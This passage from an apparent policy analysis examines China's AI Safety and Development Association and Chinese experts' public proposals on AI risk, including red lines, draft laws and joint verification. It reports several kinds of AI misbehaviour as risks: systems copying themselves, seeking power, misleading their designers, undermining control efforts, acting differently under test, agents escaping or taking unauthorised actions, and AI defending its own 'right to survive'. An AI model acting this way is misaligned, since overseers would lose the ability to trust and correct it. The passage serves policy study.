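| Universities and academic institutes | Tsinghua University; Peking University; Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| State-backed laboratories | BAAI; Shanghai AI Lab; Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute |
| Think tanks under the industry ministry | CAICT; China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) |

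Four of the five bodies that Elmgren and Guest had recommended were therefore in the association, one of them through Tsinghua. The association included China's main researchers and testers of AI risk, but not the fifth body, TC260, which writes standards, or the Cyberspace Administration, which writes rules.

Singer and colleagues were most surprised by CCID, which works on industrial development and had played little part in international AI policy. They suggest that it may provide administrative support, or that the government wanted someone to speak for industry among the safety specialists.

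Zeng's employer at the Academy of Sciences became a member, though his city institute did not, and the association lists him among its leading figures. Tsinghua has the strongest position, since the association uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Xue, Andrew Yao and Fu Ying all work at the university. Fu became the association's main public spokesperson, although its website did not list her. At the launch, the website named ten experts but did not give their roles or name a director.

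### The founding text

The association handed out a six-point initiative in Paris. Singer and colleagues reprint it in English and Chinese. Much of it comes from Xi's 2023 Initiative, including the UN's central role, help for developing countries and the warning about terrorists, extremist forces and criminal groups. But it leaves out Xi's complaints about exclusive groups, technological monopolies and coercive measures. An expert could evidently claim to implement Xi's Initiative while using only the parts that foreign safety institutes would accept.

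The founders also went beyond the Initiative. They wanted scientists and governments to agree on red lines, and they wrote of "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", which no leadership text had mentioned. The Chinese version is milder in that the association asks only for early warning, whereas in English it proposes "early warning thresholds" for such systems. Setting a threshold would mean deciding in advance how dangerous a system may become before somebody acts.

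In English, the association wants the world to be able to curb the "proliferation" of dangerous models. The Chinese text is also more pointed here, because it uses *fenfa*, which means distribution, and developers distribute a model when they publish its weights. The founders did not mention open models or define a dangerous one, and Fu defended open source that same week. But they endorsed a principle that a later critic of unrestricted release could cite.

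### How the founders stayed within official limits

Putting "development" in the name answered the objection that safety work holds China back. DigiChina found the choice unsurprising, given Xi's emphasis on balancing development and security. The Chinese name puts development first, while the usual English name puts safety first. Singer and colleagues infer that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. That is plausible, but the founders did not keep to one order in English. Tsinghua's English report on the launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline, and CGTN's *Live* (2025), the English announcement of a forum the association held that July, gives the theme as "AI Development and Security".

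The Chinese name also calls the body a network, not an association. Singer and colleagues argue that a network let the government support several rival institutions without choosing a winner. Canada, France and India had also spread the work of their institutes across existing organisations, so the founders could point to foreign examples. The drawback was that, as of June 2025, the association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its website existed only in English.

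The third choice was to start by talking to foreign institutes. This took no powers from the Cyberspace Administration and imposed no tests on Chinese developers. It also fitted the Initiative, which Xi had addressed to other governments.

The founders said little about their reasons, so much of what outsiders believe about the association is inference:

| Subject | Founders and officials | Analysts |
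|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To represent China in dialogue with safety institutes | To give China a place in international talks without binding its developers |
| Structure | To combine China's existing expertise | To avoid choosing between rival institutions |
| Government ties | "Government support" | Possibly sponsored by the state economic planner |
| Domestic role | Research on tests and standards | Few signs of one |

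The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planner, had gained influence over AI policy. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads one of its centres, publicly confirmed that the association had government support. He was the first official to do so, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. His statement does not establish which ministry, if any, gives the association instructions.

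The association's legal status is unclear. DigiChina found no clear sign that it was a government office, although some members belong to ministries and the state supervises all of them. MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* calls it "semi-governmental". In July 2026 the association still described itself as a "collaborative network" started by its members, and cited no law or decree that gave it powers. It can ask a company to share a model for testing, but there is no sign that it can require the company to do so.

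### Activity since the launch

CnAISDA's first major public event after Paris was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that people could use advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered this significant because CAICT tests models and advises the government.

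The session's most concrete result was a new edition of voluntary safety commitments for companies. An industry alliance that works with CAICT had published the first edition in December 2024, before the association existed. The 17 companies that signed it promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about their systems. The new edition added commitments to prevent risks in "frontier fields", assess misuse in high-risk situations and take part in international exchanges. It did not define the frontier risks, and it dropped an earlier reference to AI agents and robots.

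Sources differ on who signed the commitments. Concordia AI reports that five companies, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE, joined the original 17. But *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up by Singer, Elmgren and Guest in AI Frontiers, describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from the second round. The companies' published accounts of how they keep the commitments were too general to show what each company does.

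Members have produced the substantial evaluations under their own names. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab examined 18 advanced models for abilities such as cyberattack, help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. It worked with Concordia AI and used testing software from the British institute. This is an example of foreign methods entering Chinese safety research, but the laboratory could have done the work without CnAISDA.

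The association returned to the Shanghai conference on 18 July 2026, the day after Xi's speech, to hold a closed evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). They included science officials from foreign embassies and conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, India and other countries.

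Yao opened the meeting by naming three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of human thinking. He presented his Tsinghua team's safety benchmarks and its work on automated testing. A researcher from Shanghai AI Lab described a "maturity model", a scale for grading how well an organisation manages AI safety. The participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what role safety institutes should have. Tsinghua University's account mentions no joint test, agreement with a foreign institute or place in the international network.

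Some of the difficulty came from the United States, which put BAAI on its trade blacklist in March 2025. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact, but its limits are unclear for technical work on AI, so American researchers have reason to be cautious. In June, soon after China had gained a counterpart to the US AI Safety Institute, the US government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name.

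In 2026 the Chinese and US governments began their own AI dialogue under Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury. The outcomes they published give the association no role in it. The association could still supply expertise, since neither country has a fully developed system for such talks, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

### Influence at home or a contact point for foreigners?

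Singer and colleagues call the association's creation "a significant victory" for a group that had long warned of catastrophic AI risks. The group had secured a national role with government support and kept the word "existential" in its founding document. Singer and colleagues also suggest that the Politburo's 2025 session may reflect the group's influence. The session is weak evidence of that influence, since its wording may come from disaster planning. Yu's speech and the company commitments are better evidence, because they show an influential state think tank using the association to promote safety work among Chinese companies.

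The opposing view is that the association is mainly a point of contact for foreigners. In their follow-up, the same researchers wrote that China had created "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", although many observers had expected the plenum's oversight clause to produce an institute that tested frontier models. They thought the government supported the association mainly in order to take part in international discussions.

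The record to late 2026 favours the second view on domestic power. TC260 added deception and escape to its safety framework, and the Cyberspace Administration kept control of launch approvals. The association had no visible role in either. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the Minister of State Security called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks in September 2026. His ministry has far more authority than a network of research bodies. Xue and CAICT do influence policy, but they already did before 2025.

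Even in its international role, CnAISDA has competitors. Zeng leads work on a frontier AI risk report for the World Internet Conference (2026), with Xue among the advisers. Geopolitechs predicted that China's planned world AI organisation, now WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. So far that prediction looks too strong. WAICO has no G7 members, so it is a poor place to compare tests with the British or American institutes, and Tsinghua still described CnAISDA as "representing China" six days after WAICO's founding. But WAICO has a treaty, a council and a secretariat, which CnAISDA lacks.

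The advocates therefore gained only official backing to discuss catastrophic risk with foreigners on China's behalf. Individual professors had previously done so without a national title. A budget, access to models before release or a joint evaluation with a foreign institute would be evidence that the government wanted the advocates to do more than talk.

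## What Chinese experts have proposed in public, and how far the leaders' texts explain it

Many of CnAISDA's leading figures made public proposals about AI risk long before it existed. Some of those proposals also predate the leaders' texts, so their dates can help show how much the texts mattered.

### Statements written with foreign scientists

In October 2023, 24 scholars published the paper "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* names four Chinese co-authors: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, the political scientist Gao Qiqi, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu who headed an AI institute at Tsinghua. The scholars warned that future autonomous systems could adopt harmful goals, deceive people and escape human control for good, and that humanity might not survive. They wanted governments to make developers register the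 most advanced systems and to evaluate those systems for dangerous abilities. They also asked big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

That month Yao and Zhang also helped convene the first IDAIS meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The participants asked for registration, outside audits and the same one-third share of spending. They also recommended red lines. According to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), a developer would have to shut down every copy of a system that crossed one.

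The group met again in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on five such lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
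- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds. A country's access to global markets would depend on whether its regulations met global standards, "as determined by an international audit". Developers would have to use experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would stay within the lines.

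The IDAIS statement from Venice that September described enforcement in more detail. Developers of models above a set level of capability would submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. National authorities would report incidents and agree on tripwires and contingency plans. Researchers would look for ways to let states check each other's claims. These would include declarations of large training runs and might eventually include mechanisms built into AI chips. In the long term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe.

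At the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, the experts warned that some current AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", as quoted by Concordia AI. They asked for safety assurance from developers, red lines that others can verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

The London meeting of April 2026 had a narrower subject. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories predicted that groups with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They asked governments to treat the spread of these abilities and of AI-assisted biological misuse as a common threat.

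### Draft laws and essays

Legal scholars wrote some of their proposals as draft laws. Zhou Hui's group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) released a "Model Law" in August 2023 and revised it in April 2024 and March 2025. A second group, led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, published its own draft in March 2024. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the two drafts between them included special rules for large models, exemptions for open-source AI, licences for certain risky models, a new government agency for AI, fines for developers, tax credits for safety research, and a provision on keeping AGI aligned with human values.

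In the third version of the Model Law, Zhou's group added protection for whistleblowers, such as an employee who reports that a company has deliberately distorted a security assessment. Concordia AI thought that this provision echoed draft legislation in California and that the group had made few other changes on safety.

Lu Chuanying, who studies international relations at Tongji University, chose a more political venue for his essay of 5 February 2025 on what AI means for national security. It appeared in *People's Tribune*, a journal that the *People's Daily* manages. He sorted the risks into technical defects, misuse, and societies that respond badly. His examples included automated cyberattacks and the use of opaque AI systems in nuclear command. Lu argued that existential risk from AI belonged on national security agendas. He also suggested that China set up an institution to coordinate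 safety work among government, industry and researchers, and mentioned the US AI Safety Institute as a possible model.

Two months later, in a talk at the technology company Alibaba, Lu said that existential risk was more critical than AI's risks to national and military security. He argued that China and the United States could cooperate on safety because both worried about keeping AI aligned with human intentions and neither wanted advanced systems to reach irresponsible actors.

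Zhou made the boldest domestic proposal in a journal essay arguing that China needs a national AI law. AI Safety in China summarised the essay in late 2025. Zhou cited leading scientists' warnings that a misaligned superintelligent system could threaten human survival. As a step after the main law, he proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies, with strict triggering criteria to prevent abuse. He rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later. He also argued that regulating early would give China more influence over global rules, which probably appeals to officials who care little about superintelligence.

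Around the same time, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises. About 40 experts contributed. They proposed shared testing platforms, cross-border early warning, and emergency protocols under which countries would suspend risky experiments and stop deploying models once they had identified a catastrophic risk. The official accounts of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mention AI, so the report is better evidence of what experts could publish through the regulator's conference than of what the regulator thought.

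On 30 April 2026 Xue and Zeng spoke at a public meeting on Capitol Hill that Senator Bernie Sanders convened. There Xue proposed "safe zones" in which American and Chinese researchers could work on safety technology, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks together, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua, calls for joint verification in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong argues that the two countries should not wait for political trust before they cooperate, since Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and on-site inspections. AI developers could keep records that reveal any tampering, and use cryptography to prove facts about a model to outsiders without revealing its weights. Dong admits that AI is harder to verify than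 missiles, because models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### The proposals by date

| Date | Authors and posts | Venue | Main request | Leaders' words cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | International open letter | Pause giant AI experiments | None |
| August 2023 to March 2025 | Zhou Hui's group, CASS; Zhang Linghan, law professor | Unofficial draft laws | Licences for risky models, oversight of large ones | None in summaries |
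| October 2023 | Yao, Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Gao Qiqi, professors | Joint paper | Registration, evaluation, a third of research budgets | None in summaries |
| October 2023 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang HongJiang of BAAI | IDAIS, near Oxford | Registration, audits, shutdown at red lines | None in summaries |
| March 2024 | Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and ten others from China | IDAIS, Beijing | Five red lines, international audit | None |
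| September 2024 | Yao, Xue, Fu and eight others from China | IDAIS, Venice | Safety cases, incident reports, verification between states | None |
| January 2025 | Zhang and Li, CASS | University journal | A national oversight system | The plenum's oversight clause |
| February 2025 | Lu Chuanying, Tongji University | *People's Tribune* | Existential risk as a national security matter | None in summaries |
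| February 2025 | CnAISDA's founders | Paris AI summit | Red lines, early warning | Xi's 2023 Initiative |
| July 2025 | Yao, Xue, Fu and 12 others from China | IDAIS, Shanghai | Safety assurance, verifiable red lines | None in summaries |
| November 2025 | Zeng and about 40 Chinese and foreign experts | World Internet Conference | Early warning, suspension of risky experiments | Similar to Premier Li Qiang's words of July 2025 |
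| Late 2025 | Zhou Hui, CASS | Academic journal | State Council power to suspend dangerous AI | None in summaries |
| April 2026 | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and others | IDAIS, London | Joint prevention of cyber and biological misuse | None in summaries |
| April 2026 | Xue Lan, Tsinghua | Capitol Hill | US–China "safe zones" for research | None in summaries |
| August 2026 | Dong Ting, Tsinghua | Opinion article | Joint, continuous verification | Xi's "under human control" |

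"None in summaries" means that the published summaries contain no leadership phrase, though the full text may. The counts of IDAIS signatories come from the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

The similarity in the November 2025 row is in the wording. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* aims for "widely accepted governance frameworks and standards at the earliest opportunity". Four months earlier, Li had asked for a framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible".

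Experts cited the leaders openly only when writing on their own behalf or for a Chinese institution. In the joint statements they cited nobody, as one would expect, since American professors would not have signed a text that quoted Xi. The Chinese signatories may therefore still have felt a need for political cover, even though the cells for IDAIS are empty.

### Common requests and rare ones

Experts asked most often for testing, red lines and the sharing of information. Testing comes up in all the joint statements up to 2025 and in the World Internet Conference report. Red lines appear in all four IDAIS statements from 2023 to 2025. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, also proposed "yellow lines" to give a warning before a system reaches a red line.

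Information sharing had the widest range of institutional backers. In July 2024, two weeks before the plenum adopted its decision, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other bodies launched the West Bund Dialogue, a network whose members promised to share knowledge of AI risks. The sponsors included Huawei, the research institutes of Tencent and Alibaba, and a Shanghai district government. In February 2026 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, asked for joint international assessments of biological risks, including those that involve AI. They based the request on unofficial US–China talks about biosecurity (NTI and CACDA, 2026).

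Fewer experts asked for pauses. Zeng signed the open letter of March 2023, Zhou Hui wanted a power to suspend, and the World Internet Conference experts wanted one that countries would use jointly. Liu Chong later raised the idea of a US–China understanding on slowing or halting training. Under all of these proposals except the open letter, nobody would stop until a specific danger appeared. The idea of an emergency stop had official precedent. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records.

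The IDAIS statements often call for limits that would bind developers or governments, such as registration, shutdown when a red line is reached and exclusion from markets. Such limits are rare in what Chinese experts publish on their own, where the main examples are the licences in the draft laws. Scholars have been cautious in discussing limits on open models. Alibaba came close to proposing one in April 2025, when it and a standards institute under the industry ministry argued that licences for open-source AI might need stricter conditions on use than ordinary software licences.

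Some Chinese experts have publicly supported foreign inspection. In Beijing, 13 people from Chinese institutions, including the chief executive of the start-up Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research, endorsed the international audit. In Venice, 11 endorsed methods for states to check each other. Dong wanted checks by third parties. These schemes would cover every country, or at least both China and the United States. None of these experts proposed that American inspectors visit Chinese laboratories while American laboratories stayed closed.

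Two other requests do not appear in these proposals, although someone may have made them elsewhere. One is that China slow down alone. Zhou's safety valve comes closest, because it would let the State Council suspend a Chinese project whatever American companies were doing. But he presented it as a power for extreme cases, not as a way to hold back Chinese AI in general.

The experts' public proposals also do not ask China to accept American chip controls as a safety measure. The Venice signatories accepted that chips might one day contain verification mechanisms, and in Beijing they wanted to stop the most dangerous technologies from spreading. Neither position endorses export controls, because a chip that helps verify an agreement could be sold to everyone. Dong attacked export controls directly, writing that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" had become tools of American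 industrial policy and gave those controls "a respectable name". Although Dong objected to the American use of these safety tools, several of Dong's Tsinghua colleagues had signed a statement in Venice that recommended both safety cases and thresholds.

### What the public record leaves out

Much expert advice never becomes public. In July 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua institutes and others held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it. That month Geoffrey Hinton and Yao also met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, and the official account does not specify which AI risks they discussed. Experts could have made much bolder proposals at meetings like these than any in the table.

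The lack of public proposals from Chinese experts that China alone slow down is weak evidence that such proposals are prohibited. Hardly anyone in any country recommends that only their own country slow down, and a Chinese scholar may think it a bad idea for the same reasons an American would. Self-censorship could also explain the lack of proposals, and it is impossible to tell from published texts which explanation is right. Confidential interviews could settle this if experts were willing to describe what they had left out and why. Wasil and Durgin used only public statements, which they acknowledge offer no insight into private discussions.

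Chinese experts who find extreme dangers from AI far-fetched are under-represented in English, because the people who translate expert statements also choose which ones to include. Wasil and Durgin searched for terms such as "existential risk" and kept statements that acknowledged extreme dangers, without trying to describe the debate over how likely those dangers are. They attribute the existential concern to an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars. MIRI, an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, compiled its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. Concordia AI covers a much wider range, but it works on AI safety and its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. Sheehan noted that at the 2024 Shanghai conference Gao Wen called AGI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen wanted research to shift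 urgently towards safety.

The IDAIS record gives only limited support to another possibility, that experts accept wording abroad that they would avoid at home. The signatories endorsed the international audit in Beijing, and the organisers published the statements in Chinese as well as English. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) publicised the London meeting in Chinese. After the Shanghai meeting, Yao told the Chinese press that AI might become too intelligent for people to control easily, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*.

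A bigger problem is that a signature shows less than an essay. Someone who signs a long joint statement may care about only some of its demands and tolerate the rest. The 13 signatures under a call for an international audit therefore show that 13 people thought it safe to sign, but not that any of them would argue for an audit in a Chinese journal. Lu's and Zhou's essays are better evidence on that point, because Lu and Zhou each had to make the argument alone, in Chinese, for readers at home.

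### Did the leaders' texts give permission?

If experts waited for permission, their proposals should follow the leaders' texts, borrow their phrases and avoid what the leaders had not mentioned.

The early dates contradict this. Gao Wen and his colleagues warned of catastrophe in 2021, and Zeng signed the pause letter in March 2023. That July, Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Zhou's group published its first draft law in August. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the first IDAIS meeting to 18–20 October 2023. The meeting began on the day Xi announced his Initiative, so the organisers must have planned it earlier and cannot have taken the idea from the Initiative. The participants published their statement on 31 October, so the Chinese signatories had time to read the Initiative and withdraw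 if it worried them.

The content also counts against the permission theory. In March 2024 nothing in the leaders' texts supported excluding countries from global markets for weak AI rules, and the Initiative's objections to exclusive groups and coercive measures weighed against it. The signatories did not visibly suffer for signing. Xi wrote his congratulatory letter to Yao three months later, and Yao and Xue became leading figures in CnAISDA the following year. Lu's essay, too, came out 11 weeks before Xi spoke to the Politburo of "unprecedented" risks, although it followed the plenum's decision to list AI safety under national security.

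The evidence better supports a weaker version of the theory, in which eminent scientists needed no permission but the leaders' texts may have reassured less protected people and institutions. The signature lists fit this version. Four people from Chinese institutions signed the first IDAIS statement, 13 the second, 11 the third and 15 the fourth. The jump from four to 13 came in the five months after the Initiative and the Bletchley Declaration. In July 2025, after the Politburo session, two staff members of the state think tank CAICT signed for the first time. But venues and invitations could also explain the pattern, since Chinese experts could more easily attend in Beijing and Shanghai, and the organisers chose whom to invite.

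The leaders' texts also seem to have influenced how experts argued. Zhang and Li took their article's title from the plenum. Within four weeks of Xi's speech, Dong used it to introduce a verification proposal that Xi had not made.

### Did experts' ideas move up into the texts?

On this account, distinctive ideas should appear among experts before they appear in the leaders' texts, and there should be some route from one to the other.

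The human-control phrase is the best candidate for wording that leaders took from experts, because the science ministry's committee under Xue published it two years before the Initiative. "Red lines" is a possible second case. The first IDAIS group recommended them in October 2023, and Premier Li said at Davos in January 2024 that there were red lines AI must not cross. But "red line" is a common term in Chinese policy, used for instance for the minimum area of farmland, so Li's drafters could have chosen it without the scientists' influence.

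Experts certainly had ways to put proposals to officials. The IDAIS signatories presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials the day after agreeing on them in Beijing, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an account on the website of the safety organisation FAR.AI. That description comes from people with an interest in the meeting's success, and officials often praise visitors' proposals. Officials from the legislature's law-drafting commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the foreign and science ministries attended a more businesslike discussion of Zhang Linghan's draft law.

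Most of the experts' proposals still had no leader's endorsement by late 2026. These included registration of large training runs, safety cases, an international audit and spending a third of research budgets on safety. Xi did call for early warning and emergency response in 2025, which resembles what IDAIS proposed. But in July 2023, three months before IDAIS first met, Ambassador Zhang had told the Security Council that the world needed "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" and must prevent risks "beyond human control". If Xi got these ideas from below, they could as easily have come from the Foreign Ministry as from the scientists.

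Zheng Nanning's case shows how hard it is to tell whether experts influenced the leaders or the leaders influenced the experts. Three months after he lectured the Politburo, he warned the 2025 Shanghai conference that self-improving AI could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI knew of no earlier public remarks by him on the safety of the most advanced systems. He may have told the Politburo the same thing in April, or he may have felt free to speak because Xi had just raised the subject.

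### Or did events move both?

If leaders and experts were both reacting to events, they should change at about the same time, with no fixed order between them.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 fits this well. Zeng signed the pause letter four months later, and the Politburo mentioned general AI and its risks in April 2023. In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full-day forum on safety with leading Western scientists. Yao had raised safety in talks since about 2020, but spoke of it more often and more urgently in 2023. Events in 2025 followed a similar pattern. DeepSeek became famous in January, Lu's essay and CnAISDA's launch followed in February, and the Politburo met in April. However, rumours of a Chinese safety institute had circulated throughout 2024, and Lu's journal may have accepted his essay before most people had heard of DeepSeek. In 2026 escapes by AI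 agents affected both sides within weeks. Dong's article opens with a British report of 4 August on 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, and TC260 added such behaviour to its framework in September.

American chip controls had a less even effect on leaders and scientists. They explain why the leaders and Dong complained about coercive measures. But the Beijing meeting took place five months after the controls of October 2023, and its signatories did not mention them. If the controls had pushed scientists in the same direction, the meeting should have been harder to arrange and its statement more resentful.

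Events also don't explain the earliest warnings. Wasil and Durgin quote Fang Binxing, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, who wrote in 2020 that AI systems defending their own "right to survive" could fight human beings and bring disaster. Gao's paper followed in 2021, also before ChatGPT was released. The explanation is also difficult to refute, because something important happens in AI almost every month, so nearly any proposal will have a plausible event shortly before it.

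Even so, events explain the timing better than the alternatives, but they do not explain why the leaders adopted human control and early warning and not audits or registration. The leaders had their own reasons for that choice, since human control and early warning leave each government in charge, unlike an international audit. The leaders' texts explain relatively little about what the most eminent experts proposed, and more about who was willing to join them and how they presented their case. The texts probably had the most influence on proposals involving the United States, since scholars had most to fear from seeming disloyal on those.

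Whether Chinese experts withdraw support for earlier proposals would be a better test of the leaders' influence than whether they make new ones. Xi warned against overstretching national security in July 2026, after the London meeting. If Chinese scientists who once accepted verification mechanisms in chips refuse to sign a statement that includes them, the leaders' words will have narrowed the range of proposals in a way that the release of ChatGPT or DeepSeek could not explain.
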